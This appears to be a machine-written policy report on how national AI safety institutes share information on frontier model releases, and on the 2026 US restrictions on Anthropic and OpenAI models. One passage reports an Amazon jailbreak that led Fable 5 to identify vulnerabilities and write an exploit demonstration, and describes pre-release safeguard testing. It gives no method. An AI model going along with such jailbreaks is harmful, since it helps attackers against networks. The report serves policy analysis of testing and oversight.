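# Information sharing between national AI safety institutes on frontier model releases and restrictions

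## The institutes and the agreements between them

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments, including those of Canada and Kenya, have since set up or designated their own. Many have other names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025, and the American one has changed its name twice.

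The institutes mostly study frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest of these, with Chinese companies some months behind. Nearly every institute outside the United States therefore studies models that foreign companies build and a foreign government can withhold. In 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to several new models and, for some weeks in the autumn, asked developers not to give UK AISI access to new ones.

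Institutes try to make that dependence manageable by sharing information. Much of this depends on the notice, a message telling an institute abroad of a planned release or restriction, and on the lead time, the interval between the notice and when the change takes effect. An institute with an hour's lead time can prepare an answer for journalists, while one with three weeks may be able to run tests.

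### Who takes part in a release

In pre-release testing, a developer gives an institute's researchers access to a model before releasing it. The researchers try to get dangerous help out of the model or break its safeguards, and they report what they find while the company can still fix it. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic opened their models to American and British government researchers for about a year of such testing, and that the researchers found a range of previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques.

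An institute may be given access to a model that the public cannot use. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which it kept from general release because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

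A case like this involves the developer and three government parties. The home government is that of the country where the developer is based, and the home institute is that country's institute. A partner institute is one in another country that wants information or access. For Mythos, the developer was Anthropic, the home government was the US government, the home institute was the American testing centre, and the partner institute was UK AISI.

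The home government and the home institute can act quite separately. When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to hold new models back from British testers, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office with no testing centre of its own, according to Politico's reporting as relayed by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A home institute that knows a great deal about a model's capabilities may still know very little about what another part of its government is about to do with it.

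A developer's "home" government is not always obvious either. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is in California. American law applies to the parent, and the American institute has a testing agreement with the company, so the US government is the home government for notices about restrictions. An arrangement that leaves this to inference risks a dispute just when a notice is needed. It would be better to list the developers and name a home government for each.

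### Four things a partner may want

"Tell us about new models" sounds like a single request. It covers at least four, and different people hold the answer to each.

A model's release date is the developer's information. It is commercially sensitive and can change as late as the last few days before release. A partner institute wants to know the date so that it can free up staff and computing power, and warn the people in its own government who will have to respond.

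Knowing about a release does not give an institute access to the model. Only the developer can grant access, though its home government can forbid it or ask the company to wait. In September 2026, Anthropic publicly announced its Mythos 5.1 model, said that only a set of American organisations could use it, and did not give it to UK AISI. The institute knew about the release but had no model to test, so better notice would not have helped.

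Whoever ran the tests, usually the home institute or the developer, holds the results, and a contract with the developer often limits who else may see them. Such information also tends to be shared under originator control, which means a recipient may not pass it on without the sender's consent. South Korea's institute, for example, evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026 but published only a list of model names and test categories. The ZDNet Korea report *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) described the institute's first properly detailed publication, a joint study with Singapore in June 2026 of how AI agents leak data. That study still used letters in place of the global models' names. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, promised to publish as much as possible from then on, unless the company concerned refuses.

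Another kind of information is notice of a restriction, which here means any government order or request that limits who may use, test or receive a model. Only the home government can reliably give this notice, because the developer may learn of the decision late and may not be free to discuss it.

The reasons for a restriction matter as much as the fact of it. A partner told only that foreigners may not have a model cannot tell whether the model is unusually dangerous, whether the home government wants to patch its own systems first, or whether the decision has more to do with trade. In September 2026 a US official told Politico that the administration wanted to be sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. This explanation is useful to partners because if a model finds flaws that worry defenders of American networks, it will probably find some in British networks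 too, and British officials could start work on that problem without access to the model.

An arrangement can provide any one of these four and none of the others, so the existing agreements need checking against each.

### Where the institutes sit in government

An institute can share only the information it has and make commitments only about what it controls, so the table lists each main institute's place in government, whether it can compel a developer to hand over a model, and whether it has any say over export controls. These are laws that require a licence before certain goods, software or knowledge may go abroad or to foreign nationals, and they are one of the strongest tools a government has for keeping a model in the country.

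| Institute | Place in government | Can it compel access? | Say over export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office, under the reorganisation of July 2026; previously the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | No | None; the business department licenses exports |
| United States: CAISI, lately renamed CAISSI | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Department of Commerce | No; it relies on voluntary agreements | None of its own; the Bureau of Industry and Security, in the same department, runs them |
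| European Union: AI Office | European Commission, in the directorate-general for digital policy | Yes, through the Commission's powers under the EU AI Act | None; member states issue licences under EU rules |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | No | None; the economy ministry licenses exports |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, under the science ministry | No | None; chiefly the trade ministry |
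| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | No | None; Global Affairs Canada |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, with government funding | No | None; Singapore Customs |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | No | None; Department of Defence |
| France: INESIA | A grouping of existing public bodies under the national security secretariat and the economy ministry | No | None as an institute; the economy ministry licenses dual-use goods |
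| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | No | None; chiefly the Directorate General of Foreign Trade |

None of these bodies decides on export restrictions (last column), so an agreement between institutes alone cannot guarantee a warning about one. Somebody with authority over export licensing also has to agree.

The EU AI Office is the only body in the column on access with a statute behind it. Everywhere else, testing depends on consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models and depends on their goodwill, and that changing this would take legislation. UK AISI does not appear to be asking for such a power. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on 12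 October, it described its aim as contributing expertise to an industry-wide effort on standards and expressly said it did not wish to mandate requirements for developers.

The UK institute has weak legal powers, but The Star put its government funding at £360 million and described it as larger and better funded than its American counterpart. A partner that can offer something in return, such as test methods or skilled staff, is more likely to hear things early, but this influence does not give it a right to be told.

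The AI Security Institute has also just changed departments. In a fact sheet of 22 July, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the new government announced that responsibility for the institute and for AI strategy would move to the Cabinet Office, and that other departments would take over the functions of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. There is also a new AI Taskforce in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. By September the Cabinet Office was announcing the institute's senior appointments, including its new vice-chair (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026), but in October the institute's homepage still named the old department. These changes matter when someone has to send an urgent notice to the right official, and any arrangement that identifies its recipients by department will need amending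 each time responsibility moves.

The American centre has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to the centre's news list at NIST, the standards agency that houses it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and UK AISI used that name in its paper of 12 October. The change presumably follows from an executive order renaming AI "super intelligence" across the US government. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's hurry to comply with the order. Most documents from 2026 still use the abbreviation CAISI, which can also refer to the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

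NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks. The centre is to be industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, set up voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It coordinates with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. It also represents US interests abroad and is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

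Two of these tasks affect what a partner can expect from the centre. It leads the unclassified evaluations, so if a restriction is based on classified work done elsewhere, the centre may not have an explanation it can share. Its brief also includes resisting foreign regulation, so it will examine carefully any request for information that a foreign regulator might then use. Cooperation is still possible, but these tasks suggest that a partner should make narrow requests and be clear about how it will use the information.

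### The UK–US memorandum of April 2024

The oldest agreement between two institutes is the memorandum of understanding that the British and American governments signed on 1 April 2024. The public knows it through the UK government's note of its key elements, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), and a ministerial statement two weeks later, the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). In the statement, the minister presented the memorandum as a way to follow through on commitments from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

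Under the memorandum, the institutes "intend to" develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and processes; carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model; collaborate on technical research; and explore staff exchanges. They also intend to share information "across the breadth of their activities", as far as each country's laws and the institutes' contracts allow. The two governments also committed to seeking similar partnerships with other countries.

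"Intend to" is the standard wording of a document that its signatories do not mean to be legally binding. The clause on information covers everything the institutes do but commits them to little. It has no deadline, no list of events that trigger a message and no named recipient. It is also subject to national laws, including export controls and secrecy rules, and to contracts, including whatever the institute has agreed with a developer. These exceptions are likely to cover the information a partner would most like to have early, about an unreleased model or a coming restriction. The published elements do not mention release dates or restrictions, and they contain no undertaking to give notice of either a release or a restriction.

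Its writers can't be blamed much for this, since in April 2024 the US government was not restricting foreign access to particular models, and the open question was how to test them.

In late 2024 the memorandum's partners ran two joint pre-release evaluations, more than the single exercise on a public model that the memorandum envisaged. The AI Security Institute lists both on its site. One tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a report in November, and the other tested OpenAI's o1, with a report on 18 December. Both reports came out some weeks after the models did. The partner institute had each model before the public did and shared in the results. There was no formal system of notice, and the arrangement worked because both developers and both governments wanted it to.

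There is no sign that either government has withdrawn from the memorandum, and the two institutes still work together. In July 2026 they jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In October UK AISI still named the American centre among the technical authorities it works with. Kimi K3 was an easy case because neither institute needed an American company's permission or had an American secret to protect. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights, the files that let anyone run it, by 27 July. The joint assessment shows that the working relationship survived two changes of name and a change of US administration. It is weak evidence about what happens when the model is American and unreleased, and two months later the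 White House was asking American developers to keep such models from the British.

### The developers' voluntary agreements

Institutes get access to unreleased models through separate agreements that they or their governments sign with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American agreements on 29 August 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki. NIST said then that it planned to give both companies feedback on safety in close collaboration with its British partners.

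The Trump administration later reopened the terms. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) covered new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which provide for testing before deployment, assessment after it, and targeted research. These build on earlier partnerships that the parties had renegotiated to fit directives from the Commerce Secretary. A government can therefore change the terms on which its own institute gets access to a model, including any terms on sharing results abroad, without involving partner institutes in other countries.

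The British government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian developer, and a research partnership with Google DeepMind. According to the AI Security Institute, all of them include commitments to work with it. The Google DeepMind partnership covers shared data, joint publications and research, including on how to monitor a model's written reasoning. These are broad documents about research and economic cooperation, and testing is one of several topics. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

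South Korea followed in 2026. Its science ministry signed a memorandum with Google DeepMind in April and one with Anthropic on 18 June, and the Korean institute signed one with OpenAI on 17 June. 이 reported that the OpenAI memorandum covers evaluation methods, benchmarks and joint testing in Korean. The Anthropic memorandum adds adversarial testing of AI agents and the rapid sharing of information on AI vulnerabilities and cyber threats. This sharing is probably the closest thing in the Korean documents to a notice, but it is different from notice that a new model is coming or that the US government is about to restrict one.

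None of these agreements gives an institute an enforceable right to see the next model. They appear to be in force, and most of the time they work. They also give institutes notice of releases, because a company that hands over a model for pre-release testing reveals that a release is near. An institute that loses access loses this notice too. When Anthropic held Mythos 5.1 back, UK AISI lost both access to the model and its usual early view of a release, and it had no right to invoke. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days before access returned and conclude that the institute can no longer take access for granted.

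The developers' agreements can do little to give institutes notice of restrictions, because a company cannot promise to announce a decision that belongs to its government. At most, it could promise to tell an institute, where the law allows, that it has received an order or request affecting that institute, but no published account of these agreements mentions such a clause.

Contracts with developers take precedence over the memorandum between the two governments. The developers' own commitments are voluntary, and in practice the home government's wishes override them. A partner institute can therefore have both a memorandum and developer agreements and still receive nothing when the home government objects.

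### The International Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, is the one standing body that joins most of the institutes. Its founding mission statement (2024) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It builds on a statement of intent that governments adopted at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. India has since set up an institute but is not listed among the members.

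The members described themselves as technical organisations and said the Network was meant to catalyse "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". Their plans covered research, common testing practices, guidance, and the inclusion of countries at different stages of development. They envisaged joint testing exercises and sharing results from national evaluations where appropriate. Of the four things a partner may want, the founding statement covers only test results. It creates no legal duties and leaves each member to judge when sharing is appropriate.

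The Network has since narrowed its focus. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presented the change as a renewed commitment to the science of measuring and evaluating AI. The members met again in Seoul in 2026 and published a document on best practice, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* introduces.

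The Network is still active, but nothing it has published commits a member to announce a release or a restriction. Its ten members have very different relations with Washington and with one another, and they were never likely to tell each other about unreleased American models. They can agree on how to run a test and describe its result. This narrower focus is useful because, without such agreement, an institute could do little with a partner's findings even if it received them.

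### The later government deals

The United States signed "technology prosperity deals" with the United Kingdom on 18 September 2025, Japan on 28 October and South Korea on 29 October. Their subjects vary by country and include AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. In each deal, the two governments agreed to advance the partnership between CAISI and the other country's institute, with work on measurement, standards and a better understanding of the most capable models. The British deal also includes staff exchanges.

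These deals are useful to a drafter chiefly because they name the institutes in a document that governments signed at a high level, after CAISI received its new mandate. An official in London, Tokyo or Seoul who wants to propose a system of notices can present it as carrying out something Washington has already endorsed. But the deals are not binding, and their AI provisions contain no promise to give notice of a release or a restriction. Their standing also needs checking. In December 2025 the United States suspended work on the British deal, according to press reports, over trade disagreements unrelated to AI testing. Any notice arrangement tied to a wider economic deal would face the same risk.

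The most recent agreement is between the United Kingdom and Canada, and does not include the United States. On 13 October 2026, the two governments renewed a partnership from May 2024 and recommitted their institutes to working together (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). They plan regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods, and may exchange staff and coordinate evaluations. They also agreed to improve how they share information, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

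This agreement is the only published one between governments that names a route for sensitive material, which is a real advance on the 2024 memorandum. Like the others, it is a statement of political commitment, and it does not commit either country to announce releases or restrictions. The two countries can promptly share what they have learned about a new American model, but neither can tell the other about an American restriction in advance unless the US government or the developer has already informed it.

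## The US restrictions of 2026 and what other governments were told

The first hard test of these agreements came in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of its two newest models. Over the next four months, it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of a new model and asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI, then dropped the request about UK AISI. Hardly any of this was officially published. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaked letters, company statements and anonymous officials, and foreign governments seem to have relied on much the same sources.

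### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, came with strong safeguards against helping with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

UK AISI had already seen both. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was "one of only a handful of organisations" with access before release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) names the institute among the groups that spent the weeks before launch trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. The British government therefore had about as much early knowledge of this release as a partner can hope for, but that did not help it foresee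 what the US government would do three days later.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Two law firm analyses, HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), put the time allowed for compliance at about 90 minutes, while Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as taking effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its less powerful models stayed available.

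The developer therefore had at most an hour and a half's notice. If Anthropic had called its foreign partners as soon as the letter arrived, they would have had the same notice, at 10:21 on a Friday night in London and early on Saturday morning in Seoul. Only the US government could have warned them earlier, and even it was acting within days of the release.

Accounts differ on how the government had treated the models before then. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment (published in the Miami Herald as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). Both sources had an interest in how the events were reported. They may also have been describing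 different offices, since CAISI tests Anthropic's models under a voluntary agreement and has no say over export controls.

### A private letter with immediate effect

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, usually works through published rules, which foreign embassies can read. These rules set out which goods, software and technology need a licence, and for which destinations. The June letter was instead an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. According to the legal site Lawfare, such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule would involve. BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

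Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. The order covered Anthropic's foreign staff because American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export".

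Lawyers have questioned the order on several grounds. Section 744.22(b) concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreign national, including citizens of the closest US allies. Customers use Fable 5 over the internet without receiving a copy, and BIS had told industry in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

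For a partner government, though, the procedure matters more than whether the order would have survived in court. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had gone through no interagency review and had not needed one. S&P Global (2026) reported that the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but that BIS does not need their formal sign-off for an "is informed" letter. The State Department deals with allies every day, but the procedure included no set stage at which the department would learn of the order and could warn them. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained at the same hearing that major policy increasingly arrives in private letters to individual companies.

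### Several reasons for one order

In the letter, Lutnick gave the risk of diversion to military intelligence users as the reason. This official reason became public on Monday 15 June, three days after the order took effect, when Reuters saw a copy. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics. Its officials understood the real concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model past its safeguards, and said the government had offered only verbal evidence of one.

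That evidence came from researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 into identifying a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later repeated the exercise with other models. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but another laboratory with the Amazon report and access to those models could check it. UK AISI would have been a good choice because it had just spent weeks attacking the same safeguards. None of the published accounts cited here mentions anyone in Washington sending it the report.

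The official who spoke to Axios gave another explanation, that the model had to stay locked down until the US government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This explanation fits later events best, since officials gave much the same reason in September, and HSF Kramer cites a 24 June news report that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems. There was also a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the report rested on a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with the company.

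Kessler did not settle the question in July. He said BIS had acted on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and that CAISI does that sort of assessment. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. A partner institute that asked CAISI about Fable 5 in mid-June might have heard something different from what the Commerce Secretary had written.

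A foreign government would respond differently to each of these reasons. If the problem was a jailbreak, its testers could try to reproduce it. If the problem was unpatched government networks, its own departments needed to patch theirs, and each day without an explanation delayed that work. Hoefer points out that CAISI evaluates models, but no published standard links its findings to consequences. UK AISI could therefore have the model and a full set of test results and still be unable to predict a ban.

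### Access returns in stages

Two weeks after the order, on 26 June, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes its terms, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Foreign governments' own cyber defenders still could not use Mythos 5, and Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone.

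On 30 June, 18 days after the licence requirement began, a third letter removed it for both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the operative sentence, which covers exports, transfers and deemed exports. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new automated filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

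Mythos 5 took longer to reach foreign users. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the US government on access for the wider group of Glasswing partners, domestic and international. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. When the order ended on 30 June, foreign access to this more powerful version still depended in practice on talks between Anthropic and the US government, so anyone tracking only formal restrictions would have missed the remaining limits.

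As part of the settlement, Anthropic also promised designated US agencies expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notification of significant jailbreaks, and access to its threat intelligence reports before publication. Other governments got no equivalent promise, so the settlement left them no better informed about new models. Anthropic hoped the arrangement might be the start of a template for global coordination.

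### GPT-5.6 and a framework nobody outside could read

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. On 25 June, Politico reported that the administration had stepped in to limit the launch. According to HSF Kramer's summary of that and other coverage, officials had asked OpenAI to stagger the release, starting with a smaller group of approved organisations, while they looked at security concerns. OpenAI made its announcement the next day. Mayer Brown quotes the announcement without naming the company. In it, the developer said it had previewed its models to the government and, at the government's request, was starting with a "small group of trusted partners" whose participation it had disclosed to officials. The developer called this a short-term step towards a "repeatable process for future model releases".

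These accounts mention only a request, not a licence or a letter. Such requests still carry some force. Developers already knew after 12 June that BIS could restrict their models. At the July hearing, according to S&P Global, Kessler warned that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to do so if developers stay outside the government's voluntary process.

A foreign government will find a request harder to detect than an order, because a request may be no more than a telephone call. An "is informed" letter is private, but it has a date and a legal basis, and someone can leak it or challenge it in court. The GPT-5.6 limits also differed from the June order because access depended on whether an organisation was on an approved list, and nationality was not the stated test. The quoted parts of the announcement do not show whether any organisation outside the United States was on the list.

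The voluntary process dates from President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, a developer can give the government access to an advanced model up to 30 days before release, so that officials can examine its cyberattack capabilities and other risks to national security. The developer and the government can also jointly choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The order expressly creates no duty to obtain a licence or clearance. It left the details to agencies, including the criteria for "covered frontier models". By late June, the agencies had published none of these details.

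The administration had still not made the framework public on 9 September, when *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described growing unease about the secrecy.

This is frustrating for partners because the framework could supply the information a good notice needs. If developers use it, the US government will know of a major release up to a month ahead. But a partner that cannot read the document cannot tell which models it covers, whether a foreign institute may count as a trusted partner, or whether officials may tell an ally a release date. There were also reports in 2026 of curbs on what CAISI publishes, which would make partners rely more on what they are told privately.

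### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. At first this looked like the company's own choice, and Ruberry wrote on 9 September that Anthropic had "declined to submit" the model. But Anthropic's announcement mentioned coordinating with the US government to widen access, which hinted at another explanation.

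The Cabinet Office gave no explanation. A spokesperson told the trade site ITPro that the institute still worked closely with industry partners, "including Anthropic", and pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the previous week, before its release. ENISA, which had just started on Mythos 5, did not have Mythos 5.1 either.

For about two weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had chosen to exclude the institute or the US government had held the model back. British officials may have known privately. If they did not, they would have had trouble deciding whether to complain to the company's policy team about a commercial decision or to the embassy about a government restriction.

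According to Stan, Politico revealed on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them, and Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, but OpenAI and Anthropic would not comment. President Trump and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had met at the United Nations on 22 September, but Stan does not mention whether they discussed the request.

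The stated reason, the security of American systems, was much the same as in June. The senior official who gave it added that US review first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy had not previously stopped British testing, since UK AISI had access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June and to GPT-6 Astra before its release around the start of September. The Americans may have reviewed those models first and finished in time for the British to test them, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested. Either way, a partner's own experience up to August would have given it no reason to expect the request.

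The published reports do not give the date of the request, so it is unclear how much warning anyone had. Officials may have made it before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which would explain why the company held that model back. Or they may have made it in late September, setting out a practice they had already been following case by case.

### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which drew on Reuters, developers could again give the British government early access for safety testing without getting into trouble with Washington. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the change on 12 October, saying the two governments had worked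 closely together to keep the institute's access.

Narayan had reportedly lobbied for the change. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the minister credited it to a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles. Such a meeting is useful for getting a decision reversed, but not for finding out about the next one. Narayan was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

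The caution seems right. As reported, the reversal removed an American objection but did not require developers to share anything, and the coverage mentions no promise by the US government to warn the British before objecting again.

### Who outside the United States knew, and when

No allied government mentions an advance warning in the accounts of the June order. The clearest evidence comes from South Korea, whose science ministry said on Sunday 14 June, two days after the order, that it was in contact with Anthropic and still trying to establish the facts, according to *美, 앤트로픽 '미토스5' 외국인 접근 제한…정부 "사실관계 파악 중"* (서, 2026). The ministry was getting its information from the company, which had received little explanation. Korea had a direct stake because its internet security agency, KISA, had joined Project Glasswing along with Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and SK Telecom.

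The European Commission knew no more that Sunday. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was "looking closely at the practical consequences" for European users and that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission later held talks with the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that European members of Glasswing lost access without notice or a date for its return. The article counts ENISA among them but also describes the agency as still negotiating for access when the order came. The second account is more likely, because ENISA began testing only in September.

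Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, commented on the same day during a visit to Ireland. "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation," he said, before urging countries to diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). His mild response to an ally's order leaves open whether Ottawa had heard anything privately. On 7 July, Singapore's government faced a parliamentary question about the ban. The opening of its reply, published by the country's digital ministry (MDDI, 2026), discusses the usefulness of frontier models but not when the government learned of the order.

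The British case is harder to interpret. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* relays a Telegraph report that the government of Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, spent the weekend after the order lobbying for a British exemption. According to the Telegraph, a source close to Trump gave the request "zero chance". If the lobbying happened, it shows that the British government could reach the White House within a day or two. It would also suggest that the government first heard too late to influence the decision, since with earlier warning it would presumably have asked sooner.

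CAISI and its partner institutes hardly appear in these accounts. Prime ministers, ministers and ministry spokespeople spoke for their countries, and none of the accounts mentions a message from CAISI to a counterpart abroad. CAISI is in the same department as BIS, so it may have known about the letter, but it had no role in issuing it. No published agreement required CAISI to notify its counterparts.

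Politico's story on GPT-5.6 appeared a day before the limited launch, the only case in the table where anyone abroad could have learned of a restriction before it took effect. "Not stated" means that the statements and reports cited in this section do not give the answer, though the governments concerned may know it.

| US action | Who outside the US learned of it | From whom | When, relative to its taking effect |
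|---|---|---|---|
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | South Korea's science ministry | Anthropic, at least in part | First contact not stated; still establishing the facts 2 days after |
| Same order | European Commission | Not stated | Not stated; assessing the consequences 2 days after |
| Same order | Canadian government | Not stated | Not stated; prime minister commented 2 days after |
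| Same order | UK government | Not stated | Not stated; reportedly lobbying within 2 days; answered questions in the Lords 4 days after |
| Same order | Singapore's government | Not stated | Not stated; answered a parliamentary question 25 days after |
| Same order | European members of Project Glasswing | Not stated | No notice before losing access |
| Limits on GPT-5.6, launched 26 June | No government named | Politico, then the developer's announcement | Press report 1 day before |
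| Mythos 5.1 withheld, early September | UK AISI | Not stated | Not stated; public by 9 September |
| Request to keep new models from UK AISI, date not stated | UK government | Not stated | Not stated; official confirmed it on 25 September, 1 day after Politico's report |
| Reversal of that request, reported 11 October | UK government | Apparently the US government, in talks | Not stated; minister confirmed it on 12 October |

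## What institutes and their governments ask for

Ministers have asked mainly for access to models, and the institutes have asked for very little in public. In the public statements cited here, no allied government asks Washington for warning of the next restriction, though the June order and the September request gave allied governments good reason to.

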